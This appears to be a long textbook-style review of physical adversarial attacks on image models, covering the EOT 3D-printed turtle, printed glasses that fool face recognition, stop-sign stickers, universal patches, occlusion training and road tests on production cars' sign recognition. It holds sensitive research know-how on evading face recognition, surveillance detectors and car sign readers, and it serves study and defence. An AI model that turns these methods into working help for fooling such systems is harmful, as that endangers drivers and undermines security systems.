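An adversarial example fitted to one view can fail in another because the same change may help in one and hurt in the other. Suppose an attacker can brighten two patches of an object by a and b levels, where negative numbers mean darkening. The attack works in a view if the target class's lead over the true class is positive. That lead is 3a − 2b − 6 from the front and −2a + 3b − 6 from the side.

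| Attack | Change (a, b) | Lead from the front | Lead from the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | −6 | −6 |
| Front view only, limit of 4 | (4, −4) | 14 | −26 |
| Both views, limit of 4 | (4, 4) | −2 | −2 |
| Both views, limit of 8 | (8, 8) | 2 | 2 |

The front view's gradient is (3, −2), so an attacker who uses only that view brightens the first patch and darkens the second. This easily fools the classifier from the front but makes it more certain of the right answer from the side. The side view's gradient is (−2, 3), and the two gradients average to (0.5, 0.5), so EOT brightens both patches. If the attacker instead took a sign step for one view and then a sign step for the other, the steps would cancel.

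Fooling the classifier from the front alone requires a limit just above 1.2 levels, but fooling it from both positions requires just above 6. Athalye and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. An image that has to fool the classifier when rotated by up to 30 degrees needs a smaller perturbation than one that also has to fool it when shifted and resized. Their simulated solid objects, which had to fool the classifier from every side, needed an average change per pixel about a hundred times that of their flat images.

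If the range of views is too wide for the limit, no solution exists. In the extreme case, a transformation replaces every pixel with a random value, so changing the texture has no effect.

### A turtle and a baseball

Athalye and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with full access to the network and chose the target classes at random. They began with 1,000 flat ImageNet pictures, which they rotated by up to 22.5 degrees, resized, shifted, and brightened or darkened, and to which they added noise. They then made textures for 3D computer models of ten objects, including a dog, a sofa and a taxi. Each object had 20 target classes, and the textures had to work from any angle.

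Finally, they 3D-printed two of the objects in colour: a turtle that they meant the network to classify as a rifle, and a baseball that they meant it to classify as an espresso. They photographed each one 100 times while walking around it and moving it up and down.

| Examples | Views of each | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, simulated | 1,000 | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
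| 200 solid objects, simulated | 100 | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle | 100 | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Printed baseball | 100 | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Without the attack, the network correctly classified about 70% of the simulated views and all the photographs of unaltered prints. With the attack, when it missed the target class, it often chose a related one, such as revolver or holster for the turtle and coffee for the baseball.

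The network classified the turtle as a rifle from many angles and in varied light. This is a much stronger result than Kurakin's group got with their targeted attack, which lost most of its effect even in photographs taken from the front.

The researchers tested only two printed objects, too few to tell how often the method works on printed objects in general. The method worked noticeably less well on the baseball than on the turtle. Among the simulated objects, the share of views classified as the target class also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points. The photographs were not a random sample of views, and the researchers tested the printed objects only on the network they had attacked.

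### What the attacker has to simulate

To improve a texture, the attacker needs to know how each of its values affects the classifier's output in a given view. This requires computing gradients through both the classifier and the process that renders the texture as a picture, but ordinary 3D rendering software doesn't provide gradients. To compute them, Athalye and colleagues used the fact that simple rendering is linear once the position and lighting are fixed. The picture is Mx + b, where x is the texture, b is the background, and each row of the matrix M lists how much each texture value contributes to one pixel.

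Suppose one pixel in the picture takes half its colour from each of two neighbouring texture values. If brightening that pixel by one level raises the target's log-probability by 0.6, brightening either texture value by one level raises the log-probability by 0.3. Texture on the far side of the object contributes nothing to the picture, so its gradient in that view is zero.

Printing and photography are harder to describe exactly, so the researchers varied their effects randomly over wide ranges. They multiplied the brightness by 0.5 to 2 and added or subtracted up to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 38 levels out of 255. To imitate the printer's colour errors, they also multiplied each colour channel by 0.7 to 1.3 and shifted it by up to 0.15. Finally, they added simulated camera noise.

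The simulation can be crude as long as these ranges include the real conditions, but wider ranges require a larger perturbation. The method is not guaranteed to work for views outside the chosen distribution. Athalye's group expected that a better printer, or a more detailed model of the colours it can produce, would have let them use smaller perturbations.

### Measuring a printer's colours

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) built such a colour model for vehicle-roof decals meant to fool software that analyses aerial images. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, and the printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than requested. They then ran EOT twice with otherwise identical settings, once with an evenly spaced set of digital colours and once with the colours the printer could produce.

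In simulated scenes, the effect of restricting the attack to printable colours depended on the network under attack. Shrestha and colleagues subtracted the success rate of an ordinary decal of the same size from the attack's success rate, because any object on a roof can cause errors. By this measure, the restriction raised the attack's success on three of six networks that label each pixel from a fixed list of classes, by 12 percentage points on one of them. It lowered success on two of four detectors and on a network that takes its classes from a written prompt.

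When the team put printed decals on toy vehicles and photographed them, none of the attacks succeeded. The test was too small to rule out a true success rate as high as 13.3%, so the result is consistent with the 12.1% predicted in simulation.

### Cameras and distance

*Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) points out that early physical attacks, including EOT, assumed that a camera's lens, sensor and software preserve the adversarial pattern. But cameras process what their sensors record, for instance by removing noise and adjusting colours, and this processing differs between cameras.

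In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues photographed the same scenes with two cameras and four phones. An older printed pattern, designed to hide the person displaying it from a detector, worked in 35% of the pictures from one camera and in none from one of the phones.

To make a pattern that works on any camera, they trained a neural network to imitate a camera's processing, with six adjustable settings for colour, tone and noise removal. Gradients can pass through this network, unlike the software it imitates. The attack then alternates between improving the pattern and searching for the camera settings that weaken it most. The table gives success rates from 20 photographs per device:

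| Version of the attack | Range over six devices | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No camera model | 55% to 85% | 70% |
| Camera model, no search for the worst settings | 50% to 80% | 68% |
| Camera model and search for the worst settings | 90% to 100% | 96% |

Adding the camera model alone did not help. The gain came from optimising against the worst settings instead of EOT's average, which makes the problem closer to the min-max problem of adversarial training, with the roles of attacker and defender swapped.

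Most attacks simulate a distant object by shrinking its picture, but in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues found that the result looks less like a real photograph as the distance grows. Air scatters light and shifts colours towards that of the sky, the lens and sensor blur detail, and the camera's software then sharpens the picture and adjusts its contrast. If haze removes a fifth of the light from an object, two patches that differ by 50 brightness levels up close differ by only 40 at the camera. The team modelled these effects with just 15 adjustable numbers, which they fitted to photographs of prints taken at different distances.

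With the better model, Cheng and colleagues ran into the same kind of conflict as in the two-view example. Only the coarse parts of a pattern are visible from far away, and the coarse pattern that worked best at long range differed from the one that worked best close up. They first optimised mainly for distant views, then added fine detail for near views while penalising any change to the coarse pattern. The fine detail does not interfere with the distant views because the camera can't resolve it from there.

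### More realistic rendering

For cars and other solid objects, the quality of the rendering matters most. Renderers that simulate light realistically usually provide no gradients, while differentiable renderers provide them but simplify the lighting and materials. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, used both kinds. A realistic renderer drew the street and the plain parts of a car, and a differentiable one drew the parts with the adversarial pattern. They also adjusted how the flat pattern maps onto the curved bodywork, so that a printed sheet would stretch as little as possible when stuck on.

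They optimised the pattern against Faster R-CNN, stuck it to a model car at 1:20 scale and filmed the car on a turntable. These are the shares of frames in which three detectors found the car:

| Pattern on the car | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 62.5% | 84.1% |
| Full method | 9.1% | 1.1% | 70.5% |
| Differentiable renderer only | 50.0% | 78.4% | 77.3% |
| No adjustment for curved surfaces | 45.5% | 79.5% | 81.8% |

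Leaving out either improvement reduced the attack's effect on Faster R-CNN by more than half. YOLOv3 detected the car more often with either of the weaker patterns than with no pattern. The test used one car in one setting and was probably quite small, since the percentages all match whole numbers of frames out of 88.

Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) built their simulation in *R-PGA* from photographs. Their renderer represents an object as a large number of small, translucent blobs fitted to pictures taken from many sides. It stores surface colour separately from lighting, so the attacker can change the light during optimisation without changing the pattern.

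Lou and colleagues also changed how EOT samples its views. An attack can do well on average and still fail completely from a few positions, and they found that three earlier methods failed from similar angles. Their attack keeps a running difficulty score for each combination of angle, distance and lighting, and samples the difficult ones more often. It uses the same exponential weighting that WARDEN applies to difficult training examples, so a combination with a score of 0.9 is drawn about twice as often as one with a score of 0.2.

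They measured success by average precision, which is 1 for a detector that finds every car without false alarms. On about 1,200 photographs of a toy car, the pattern reduced YOLOv3's average precision from 0.913 to 0.284. The best competing method reduced it to 0.345. In simulation, where they could test each part of the method separately, the full method reduced average precision to a mean of 0.068 across six detectors. Removing the model of lighting raised this to 0.126, and sampling all views equally raised it to 0.097.

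The attack was still less effective in reality than in simulation. YOLOv3's score fell to about 4% of its original value on simulated cars but only to 31% on the photographs, although the two tests used different cars and surroundings.

Researchers still build on EOT. *Tex3D* (2026) applies it to the textures of objects that a robot handles, to disrupt the model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider EOT and differentiable rendering a fairly mature answer to changes of view and lighting, and see transfer to unfamiliar networks as the larger obstacle. Lou's simulated results support their view of transfer. The pattern optimised against YOLOv3 cut that detector's average precision from 0.525 to 0.023. On DINO and GLIP, two newer detectors not used in the attack, average precision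 fell only from 0.899 to 0.742 and from 0.939 to 0.675, respectively.

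## Physical attacks that limit the area instead of the strength

Someone who wears printed glasses or puts stickers on a road sign alters only a small part of what a camera sees, but can alter that part as much as the printer allows. An epsilon-ball instead lets every pixel change, but only slightly. Training a network on adversarial examples from an epsilon-ball gives it weak and uneven protection against attacks that concentrate their changes in one area.

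### A mask in place of an epsilon

A mask, M, has one entry for each pixel value, which is 1 where the attacker may change the image and 0 elsewhere. The attacker's problem becomes

$$\max_{\delta}\; J(x+M\odot\delta,\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le x+M\odot\delta\le 255$$

where ⊙ multiplies the mask and the perturbation entry by entry. Under the mask, only the valid range of pixel values limits the change, along with the colours a printer can produce.

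Kurakin and colleagues drew this contrast between their own images and the printed glasses in *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016). They added that Sharif's group had used a longer optimisation than the fast method and had designed the glasses to survive printing.

The glasses covered about 6.5% of a 224 by 224 colour image. This is how a strong change under such a mask compares with a weak change everywhere:

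| Change | Pixel values changed | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 16 levels | 150,528 | 16 | 6,208 |
| 6.5% of values by 128 levels | 9,784 | 128 | 12,661 |

The masked change is far outside the 16-level ball, and its L2 distance is twice that of a 16-level change to every pixel. Yet if the loss were linear and equally sensitive to every pixel, the masked change would raise it only about half as much. A masked attack therefore works best where the network is unusually sensitive, and in face recognition the area around the eyes is likely to be such a place.

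Cameras also pick up strong local changes more reliably than faint changes spread across the whole image. When Sharif and colleagues let the attacker alter a whole face digitally, an average change of 1.7 levels per pixel was enough to fool the network every time. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 levels per pixel, so they expected such faint changes to be lost. Nobody could apply them exactly to a real face either. An attacker who alters a road sign has another reason to use a mask, because the epsilon-ball also allows changes to the background, which the attacker doesn't control.

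A mask resembles an L0 limit, but it keeps the altered pixels together instead of letting the attacker scatter them. Gilmer and colleagues note that the best-known altered stop signs count as small changes only under the L0 norm, and only if the limit is fairly large. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) separates norm-limited attacks from physically realisable ones, which have to survive printing, lighting and changes of angle. Kurakin's printed images fit both categories.

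### Printed glasses

Restricting the attacker to the glasses barely reduced the attacks' success in digital tests. Sharif and colleagues simulated attacks on three face recognition networks, and the attacks succeeded every time in five of six experiments. In the sixth, attackers tried to impersonate particular people to a network that recognised 2,622 celebrities, and 91.67% of attempts succeeded.

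The researchers optimised the pattern for each pair of glasses over many photographs of its wearer, with penalties for abrupt colour changes and for colours the printer could not reproduce. Three of them then wore the printed glasses in physical tests on two networks, one that recognised 10 people and one that recognised 143. They took 30 to 50 photographs of each wearer per session.

A dodging attack succeeds if the network identifies the wearer as anyone else. Five of the six dodging tests succeeded in at least 97% of photographs. In the sixth, the standard frames never worked. The researchers suspect that this was because the wearer was the only person with glasses in that network's training pictures, so the network associated glasses with him. Larger frames, covering 10% of the image, worked in 80% of photographs.

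Impersonation was much less predictable. The last column counts only answers that passed a confidence threshold, which the researchers set at 0.85 for the smaller network and 0.90 for the larger one:

| Network | Wearer | Target | Success | Success with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people | B | Wearer C | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people | C | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
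| 143 people | A | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Some faces seem to be hard for a particular person to imitate. An attacker with a success rate of one in six could still get through a door that allows unlimited attempts. The thresholds, a simple defence, stopped two of the six impersonations, and the networks still accepted about 92% of genuine photographs.

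The experiment involved three wearers, a fixed camera distance, neutral expressions and a room without outside windows. The attacker had full access to both networks. In a digital test without that access, Sharif's group altered glasses in photographs using only the output of Face++, a commercial recognition service. All four impersonations succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries each.

The same researchers reported more robust and less conspicuous glasses in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019). *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) reports that glasses designed with a generative network made the system name the intended person in an average of 67.58% of video frames. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes adversarial patterns that other researchers have put on face masks, medical bandages and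 3D-printed pieces that fit over the face.

*Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021) compares adversarial make-up with randomly chosen make-up, a control that many of these studies lack. Two cameras filmed participants as a surveillance system would, and the attacker had no access to the recognition network. The system identified participants in 47.57% of frames without make-up, 33.73% with random make-up and 1.22% with adversarial make-up. Ordinary make-up accounts for about 13.8 percentage points of the drop, and the adversarial design for another 32.5.

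### Stickers on a stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) altered road signs, which cameras see from a much wider range of positions than a face at a door. They shaped their masks to look like graffiti, on the theory that people expect vandalism and ignore it. Like EOT, their method optimises one pattern over many views, but it uses real photographs of the sign as well as simulated changes.

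The researchers attacked two small classifiers, trying to make each label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. One was trained on 17 types of US sign and had a test accuracy of 91%. The other was trained on German signs, with US stop signs added, and had an accuracy of 95.7%. The researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees, and then filmed it from a car travelling at up to 20 miles an hour.

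| Alteration | Classifier | Target class, 15 positions | Target class, from the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster of a whole sign, subtly altered | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-like lettering | US signs | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

Both classifiers nearly always recognised the unaltered sign. The graffiti-like lettering failed five times, all from 10 feet away or closer, so it worked better at a distance. With the black and white stickers, the US classifier never gave the speed limit a probability above 0.79. A confidence threshold of 0.85 would have rejected all of its speed limit readings, but a car using that threshold would still not have recognised the stop sign.

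The method also worked on ordinary objects. A sticker made Inception v3 classify a microwave as a phone from nine of ten positions. Another made it classify a coffee mug as a cash machine in 71.4% of photographs and as something other than a mug in the rest.

These tests made the attack easier because the researchers cropped every photograph by hand so that the sign lined up with the images used to design the pattern. When they cropped at random but kept most of the sign in view, the US classifier misclassified the sign in 90% of cases and chose the target class in 70%. For the German classifier, the figures were 100% and 60%.

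### The argument over detectors

Lu and colleagues used these altered signs to support their objection that detectors are harder to fool than classifiers. In October 2017, they ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on them, and both still detected the signs. At the time, they saw no evidence that any physical pattern could keep fooling a detector as the view changed.

Evidence appeared within months, in December 2017, when Eykholt's group published *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, which described posters and stickers that fool YOLO. The group's fuller study, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), found that the patterns designed for classifiers were not enough, which supported part of the objection. YOLOv2 missed a stop sign bearing stickers with new patterns in 85.0% of video frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. Other stickers, which people would probably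 overlook, made the detector report stop signs that did not exist.

Lu's group also fooled detectors that December, using large changes. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) describes one result in which Faster R-CNN found the altered sign but labelled it a vase. The signs in *ShapeShifter* (2018) were also conspicuous and fooled Faster R-CNN. People would probably notice the alterations and might guess their purpose, but would still recognise a stop sign.

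Lu's group was therefore right about the signs it tested and too pessimistic about attacks on detectors in general.

Most of these tests used only stop signs because, as Pavlitska and colleagues explain, the general-purpose detectors had not learned any other traffic signs. Later attacks on signs have used shadows, imitation raindrops and a translucent sticker on the camera lens. The sticker stops a detector from finding stop signs without anyone touching a sign.

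### One patch for any scene

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané et al., 2017) describes a sticker that works in scenes the attacker has never seen. The patch replaces whatever it covers. Brown's group optimised it with EOT over random photographs, positions, sizes and rotations. Because the attacker has no particular clean image in mind, an epsilon-ball has no natural centre.

In their best-known demonstration, the network VGG16 classified a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook as a banana, with 97% confidence. When the researchers put the printed patch on the table, the network classified the scene as a toaster, with 99% confidence.

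The researchers also tested each patch size by digitally pasting patches at random positions on 400 ImageNet photographs. The patches were far more effective than a picture of a real toaster, which shows that the network was not simply recognising a second object. They think the attack exploits the way classifiers learn. A training photograph may show several things but has only one label, so the network learns to classify the photograph by whatever stands out most, and the patch stands out more than any real object.

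The printed patch was tested on Demitasse, a phone app whose network had not been used to make the patch. It worked only when it filled a large part of the picture. Its colours had not been adjusted for the printer, so the test doesn't separate the effect of printing from that of an unfamiliar network.

Brown's group did use an epsilon limit to disguise the patch. The patch had to stay within epsilon of a chosen design, so epsilon controlled how closely it resembled that design. The patch could still change the scene as much as the design itself would. In a related test, a patch made to look like a tie-dyed peace sign kept much of its effectiveness.

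The researchers argued that defences against small perturbations would encourage attackers to use large ones. Many systems run without anyone checking their inputs, and a person who notices a strange sticker may take it for art.

### Testing epsilon-ball defences on stickers and patches

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested directly whether epsilon-ball defences help. They used the glasses, the stop-sign stickers and the patch to attack networks defended with adversarial training or randomised smoothing. All the attacks were digital, which makes the tests harder for the defender in one respect, because the patterns did not have to survive printing or a change of view.

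The defences worked against the perturbations they were built for. Under a 20-step PGD attack at an epsilon of 8, an ordinary face network had an accuracy of 0%, while one trained with epsilon raised gradually to 16 had an accuracy of 73.6%. On traffic signs, the same training raised accuracy from 24.7% to 86.8%.

The best adversarially trained network was less than 40% accurate against the glasses once the attack was strong enough. It also misclassified more than 30% of clean faces, compared with about 1% for the ordinary network. Randomised smoothing did worse, with accuracy below 20% under fairly weak attacks and often close to zero under strong ones.

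The results for stickers and patches were more mixed. The table gives accuracy under attack, using the settings that the researchers selected as best for each defence and task:

| Network | Stickers on stop signs | Patch on 5% of a face | Patch on 20% of a face | Patch on 5% of a sign | Patch on 20% of a sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.0% | 80.7% | 9.8% | 75.9% | 33.1% |
| Adversarial training, epsilon up to 16 | 42.5% | 48.3% | 23.5% | 86.9% | 51.1% |
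| Randomised smoothing | 62.5% | 62.0% | 24.7% | 83.3% | 48.8% |

Epsilon-ball training helped against stickers on traffic signs, though the test used only 40 stop signs. On faces, it made the network considerably more vulnerable to a small patch. It helped against a patch covering 20% of the face, but the network still misclassified more than three quarters of the faces.

Wu and colleagues considered that training against norm-limited attacks might be too difficult to succeed, or that it might succeed but against the wrong kind of attack. The good results against attacks inside the ball support the second explanation.

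A linear loss shows how the mismatch can arise. Suppose training ensures that changing every pixel by 16 levels raises the loss by at most 1. A patch can change a pixel by up to 255 levels, almost 16 times as much. If all of the network's sensitivity lies under the patch, the patch can raise the loss by almost 16. If the sensitivity is spread evenly over the image, a patch covering 5% of it can raise the loss by only about 0.8. Epsilon-ball training limits the total sensitivity but doesn't require the network to spread it out. Deep networks are not linear over such large changes, so this example doesn't predict the size of the effect.

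### Training against occlusion

Wu and colleagues replaced the epsilon-ball in adversarial training with a single rectangle of fixed size, which the attacker may put anywhere in the image and fill with strong noise. They reasoned that glasses, stickers and patches all cover part of an object, and that the need to avoid suspicion limits the size of the covering more than its shape or position.

For any one rectangle position, the permitted changes form a box, as they do in an L-infinity ball, so PGD works inside it. The full set of permitted images is not convex, because the average of an image with a rectangle at the top and one with a rectangle at the bottom has changes in both places, which the rule forbids. The training method therefore first moves a plain grey rectangle around the image to find where the loss is highest, then runs PGD inside the rectangle at that position. A faster version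 uses the gradient to pick a few promising positions.

On the 40 stop signs with stickers, this training raised accuracy to 90.5%, compared with 62.5% for the best epsilon-ball defence. It also did much better against the glasses, even though the frames are not rectangular. Against patches of increasing size, the results were:

| Patch area | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
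| Faces, ordinary training | 99.3% | 80.7% | 41.2% | 19.4% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| Faces, occlusion training | 99.3% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 81.2% | 24.2% |
| Signs, ordinary training | 98.4% | 75.9% | 58.6% | 40.7% | 33.1% | 22.5% |
| Signs, occlusion training | 94.7% | 90.7% | 88.4% | 81.8% | 72.3% | 58.7% |

The rectangles used in training covered about 10% of each face and 5% of each sign. Protection extends somewhat beyond those sizes, but on faces it drops sharply as the attacked area grows from 20% to 25%. Area now plays the role that epsilon did, because the defender still has to guess how much the attacker will change.

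Occlusion training lowered accuracy on clean traffic signs but not on clean faces. The version that worked best against stickers reduced accuracy on clean signs from 98.7% to 92.5%. The face network had to distinguish only ten people, so its near-perfect scores may not carry over to a larger system.

Later researchers have used the rectangle attack as a test. In *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (2022), an adversarially trained baseline was 87.5% accurate against this attack on CIFAR-10 and 60.3% accurate on TinyImageNet, a harder set of small photographs. These figures don't establish how well epsilon-ball training works on faces or road signs, because the images and networks are very different.

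Wu's group left open whether anyone could certify robustness to such attacks. *PatchCleanser* (2021) showed that this is possible by presenting a certified patch defence that works with any image classifier. Its guarantee covers only patches, so it complements an epsilon-ball certificate.

### Patches that survive distance

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) states that patches have become the most common means of physical attack. The paper deals with the loss of fine detail as a camera moves away.

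Bagley and colleagues therefore build the patch from superpixels, which are irregular regions of a single colour, and optimise the regions' boundaries along with their colours. This gives the attacker less freedom. More and smaller regions make the attack stronger under ideal conditions but less robust to changes of scale. They report that their patches hid people from a detector better than earlier designs did, in both digital and physical tests.

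The physical tests are unusually easy to repeat. The researchers displayed patches on a screen and used life-sized cardboard cut-outs instead of people, so differences in printing, posture and placement could not affect the comparison. But a screen does not reproduce printing errors or the folds of a shirt, so the results may not apply fully to clothing.

Flat patches also tend to fail when the camera moves around an object, so many researchers now cover the whole surface. Liu and colleagues optimise such a texture against several detectors at once to help it fool unfamiliar ones. Including detectors with very similar gradients adds little, while very different gradients would change the pattern in conflicting ways. Their method adjusts the conflicting gradients to make them compatible. The resulting textures fooled detectors that were not used to design them. When the researchers included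 other tasks in the optimisation, the same texture could also mislead networks that label each pixel or estimate distance.

### Tracking and infrared cameras

A surveillance system has more than one chance to notice a person. If a patch hides its wearer in 80% of frames, and the frames are independent, the detector has an 89% chance of finding the wearer at least once in ten frames. Real frames are not independent, because a patch that works in one frame is likely to work in the next, so the per-frame success rate alone doesn't determine the chance of detection over several frames.

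Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) argue in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* that researchers should measure an attack's effects over time. Many systems combine a detector with a tracker, which links detections into a path for each person. Recent attacks try to make the tracker swap two people's identities or follow a false path. An attack that rarely hides anyone could still do serious damage if it attaches the wrong identity to a person for a long time.

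Many systems pair an ordinary camera with a thermal one, especially at night. A thermal camera records heat, so a printed colour pattern that fools the ordinary camera may have no effect on it. Researchers have built patches and clothing that work on both kinds of camera. Some of the clothing stays inactive until the wearer switches it on, so testing it before then would not reveal the attack.

An epsilon defined on the pixels of one colour photograph does not cover the heat pattern or the sequence of frames. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe defences as fragmented, because one that works for one patch or camera often fails for another. They suggest combining partial checks, such as looking for sudden changes of identity or for people who appear on one camera but not on the other.

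## What happens when the target is a complete product

A car that reads road signs shows the driver a symbol on the dashboard. Before showing it, the car's software may combine the neural network's results from many video frames, track the sign as the car moves, keep it in memory once it is out of view, and check it against a map or another sensor. An attacker usually knows neither the network nor the software around it, and has to design a pattern on a substitute network and hope that it also fools the real one. A pattern that fools the substitute on a single frame may therefore have no effect on the symbol the driver sees.

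### Thirty tests on four production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how often published attacks work on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limit signs, and one both, for a total of five functions to attack.

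Wang's group chose three sticker attacks that hide a sign from a detector, published by Eykholt's group in 2018, Zhao's in 2019 and Jia's in 2022. In earlier physical tests, all three had fooled networks they weren't designed against, and Jia's had also fooled one unnamed production car. None of the original teams had released its code, so Wang's group rebuilt the attacks with advice from the inventors. On the original networks, Eykholt's rebuilt attack succeeded 60.5% of the time (the published rate was 63.5%), Zhao's 84.5% (published 60.5%) and Jia's 98.7% (published 98.8%).

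The researchers designed each attack once on YOLOv5 and once on Faster R-CNN. They tested all 30 combinations of three attacks, two substitute networks and five functions, running each combination three times. They drove at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. An attack counted as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which meant before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. All the cars displayed every unaltered sign.

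| Attack | Success on unfamiliar networks in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Overall | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack had no effect. In the other two, which involved the same car, the attack hid the stop sign in all three runs. All six attacks on that car's speed limit function failed. The published success rates did not predict these results. The attack with the highest rate failed in every combination, and the one with the lowest was one of the two that worked.

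Three runs per combination are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. An attack that works 37% of the time would succeed in all three runs about 5% of the time, and one that works 63% of the time would fail in all three equally often. The team explains that testing 14 signs three times took more than two hours per car, and that the lighting would have changed if they had done many more runs.

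Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That looks generous. The figure counts every car sold by five brands, and the team tested one model from each of four of them. (They named five candidate models and withheld which four they used, under an agreement with the manufacturers, whom they told about the results.)

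### A sign the car does not forget

The researchers found a feature of the cars that may explain some of the failures. They parked each car in front of a sign, displayed it for one or three seconds, and hid it. They then waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past its position. Three of the four cars behaved every time as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position. Wang's group calls this spatial memorisation.

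This kind of memory makes a real sign hard to hide. The car has many chances to detect the sign as it approaches, and it stores the sign after a single detection, so the attack must prevent every detection. Inventing a sign is easier, because the attacker needs the car to detect the false sign only once.

Suppose the car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that has a 90% chance of hiding the sign each time has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of hiding it all 20 times. An attack that creates a false sign needs to work only once, so even with a 10% chance each time, it succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

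| Chances to detect the sign | Hiding it, 90% success at each | Inventing it, 10% success at each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

Neighbouring frames tend to succeed or fail together, so treating them as independent is a simplification. If all 20 chances always succeeded or failed together, the probabilities would stay at 90% and 10%. A real approach lies between full independence and full dependence.

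The number of chances the car has to store a sign is also uncertain. During a five-second approach, a camera that takes 20 frames a second gives it 100 chances if a single frame is enough, but only five if the car has to see the sign for a full second, the shortest display Wang's group tried.

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two formulas. They divide the approach into n equal stretches and measure fᵢ, the share of frames in stretch i on which the attack works. The distance at which the car first detects a clean sign is d, its speed is v, and the time it needs to store a sign is t. The car then has d/(vt) chances, and

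$$\text{hiding}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)},\qquad \text{inventing}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

For example, a car that detects signs at 30 metres, travels at 15 metres a second and needs half a second to store a sign has four chances to store it, two in the far half of the approach and two in the near half. An attack that works on every frame in the far half and on half the frames in the near half has an average success rate of 75%, but its probability of hiding the sign for the whole approach is only 1² × 0.5², or 25%.

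The formulas also imply that a sign is harder to hide from a slow-moving car. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles an hour, but less than 4 seconds at 30 miles an hour. The rooftop tests therefore gave the cars far more chances to detect each sign than they would have had on a road, and the 6.67% may understate how well the same stickers would work at normal speeds.

### Old attacks under a stricter measure

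Most earlier studies average an attack's success over all frames or distances, which conceals a stretch of road where it hardly works. Wang's group printed the three attacks again and filmed stop signs outdoors from up to 30 metres away, using the networks on which the original teams had designed their attacks. They then estimated the chance of hiding the sign for a whole approach, averaged over speeds from 25 to 35 miles an hour and storage times from 0.05 seconds to one second:

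| Attack | Average over all distances | Worst 5-metre stretch | Whole approach, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues (2018) | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues (2019) | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues (2022) | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

Eykholt's attack worked on every frame taken from more than 25 metres away, but on only a tenth of frames taken between 5 and 10 metres. At that closer range, a car with this kind of memory would have detected the sign.

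On six networks that the attacks had not been designed for, the average success rate over distances was 39.1%, while the estimated rate for a whole approach was 12.6%. So even when the attacker has to rely on transfer, much of the gap between the published rates and the rooftop results could come from how earlier studies counted success.

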